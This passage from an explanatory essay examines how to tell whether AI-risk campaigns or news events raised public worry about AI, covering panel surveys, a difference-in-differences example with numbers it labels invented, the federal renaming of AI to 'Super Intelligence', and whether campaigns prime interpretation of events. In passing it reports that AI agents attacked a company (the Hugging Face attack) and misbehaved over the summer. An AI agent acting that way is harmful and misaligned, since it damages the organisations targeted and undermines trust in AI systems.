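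About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the leaders were marketing their products. So the warnings may have persuaded a lot of people. But we can't tell from a poll taken that week whether people were responding to the resignation, the essay, the incidents or something they had watched a year earlier.

### Comparing places with and without advertisements

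Timing is more useful for ruling out causes than for proving them. Advertisements that started in 2026 can't have raised concern in 2023, but if concern had risen in 2026, any cause active that year could have been responsible. A flat trend also doesn't prove that campaigns failed, because concern might have fallen without them as people got used to chatbots.

Re-interviewing the same people can measure a change in opinion more precisely than surveying two separate samples. In its June–July 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned 1,320 Americans, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in February or March. Each survey has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the margin for a change between two separate samples would be about 4.9 points. If people's two answers have a correlation of 0.7, interviewing the same people reduces that margin to about 2.7 points. A panel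 can also show who changed their answers, but it can't show why unless some members saw a campaign and others didn't.

The Future of Life Institute created an opportunity to find out when it started advertising in five states. A researcher could survey people there and elsewhere before and after the advertisements ran. These numbers are invented:

| Share who are very worried about AI | Before | After | Change |
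|---|---|---|---|
| States with advertisements | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| States without advertisements | 42% | 49% | +7 points |

$$\text{estimated effect} = (50 - 40) - (49 - 42) = 3 \text{ points}$$

People in every state heard about the Anthropic resignation, so the seven-point rise in the states without advertisements estimates how much worry would have risen from national news alone. The difference-in-differences method subtracts this from the ten-point rise in the states with advertisements, which leaves an estimated effect of three points. A campaigner who surveyed only the states with advertisements would have credited the campaign with all ten.

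The method assumes that worry would have risen equally in both groups of states without the advertisements, which could easily be false. The institute chose its five states, and may have picked ones where worry was already growing or where a close election had politicians talking about AI. A dispute over a data centre in one of them could also raise worry by itself. To check, the researcher could compare the two groups in the year before the campaign. If worry was already growing three points faster in the chosen states, the advertisements probably added nothing.

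Other problems would make the campaign look less effective than it was. People in other states may see the advertisements online or in news reports, which would raise worry in the comparison group too. A statewide poll also includes many people who never saw an advertisement.

Five states are also very few. Suppose that worry in each state drifts for local reasons, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With five states on one side and 45 on the other, the margin of error for the estimated effect would be about 2.8 points even if the researcher interviewed every resident:

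$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{3^2}{5} + \frac{3^2}{45}} \approx 2.8$$

An ordinary national poll would be far less precise. About 9% of Americans live in those five states, so a poll the size of Politico's would include roughly 185 of their residents, with a margin of error of about 7 points in each survey.

It is unclear whether anyone has published such a comparison for AI advertisements. The institute could produce better evidence by listing twice as many areas as it can afford to advertise in and choosing half of them at random, much as Governor Perry's campaign let researchers do in Texas. People can find a YouTube video or a book anywhere, so there are no states without exposure to use for comparison.

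### When the government renamed AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter notes that the order did not change the legal definition. But it created a problem for pollsters, because campaigners use almost the same term for a system that doesn't exist yet.

Suppose a pollster asks every year whether the government should ban superintelligence. In 2025, respondents who knew the word would have thought of a future machine that escapes human control. In 2027, they may think of the program that drafts their emails, and say no. Support for a ban would fall even though their opinion of the dangerous system had not changed. Reported worry about superintelligence could rise, however, because people would now also associate the word with job losses and deepfakes. The change in meaning will also affect counts of searches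 and newspaper mentions, so MIRI could not safely treat more talk of superintelligence as a sign that the public had heard its argument.

Pollsters can avoid much of this by keeping "artificial intelligence" in their old questions and defining superintelligence whenever they use it. They could also measure the effect of the name by asking a random half of the sample about each term. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but it changed the wording for its next survey. The share of people who were mainly concerned barely changed, from 37% to 38%, but Pew had not asked both versions at once, so a real change in opinion could have hidden an effect of the wording.

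### Preparing people for events

Some campaigners might accept that incidents and resignations raised worry in September but argue that campaigns contributed by shaping how people interpreted them. On this view, a person who reads that AI agents attacked a company may see an ordinary computer security failure, while someone who has already heard the argument about systems with the wrong goals will see an early example of that problem. Campaigns would then have a delayed effect that a survey taken straight after a video could not detect.

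The opposing view is that events caused the rise in worry. Concern jumped in 2023, when people first encountered capable chatbots, and stayed flat through the most expensive campaigns. *The Argument*'s staff expect salience to respond to events in a similar way. Jain compares AI with abortion in the United States, where polls gave little indication of how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Campaigners also tend to speak up when AI is already in the news, so they can appear to have caused the interest they were responding to. Fear of nuclear war had likewise peaked a year before *The Day After* aired.

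The Engagious focus groups provide some evidence for each side. The Hugging Face attack moved conservatives when executives' warnings had not, but most participants first heard of it from a script that included an explanation of what it might mean.

Quinnipiac's September poll offers only modest support for the idea of preparation. Asked which worried them more, 52% of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Even after AI agents had misbehaved over the summer, most people did not choose the danger that MIRI and ControlAI try to explain. There is no earlier result for the same question, so we can't tell whether 33% was a large increase.

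Hou and colleagues could test the idea by asking the people who read their warnings or neutral articles earlier in 2026 how they interpreted the Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic resignation. If campaigns prepare people, those who read the warnings should be more likely to describe the attack as a loss of control, and the gap in worry between the groups should have widened since the spring. If events change beliefs without help from campaigns, the groups should give similar answers. With 97 people in the warning group and about 700 in the others, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, even if everyone replied.
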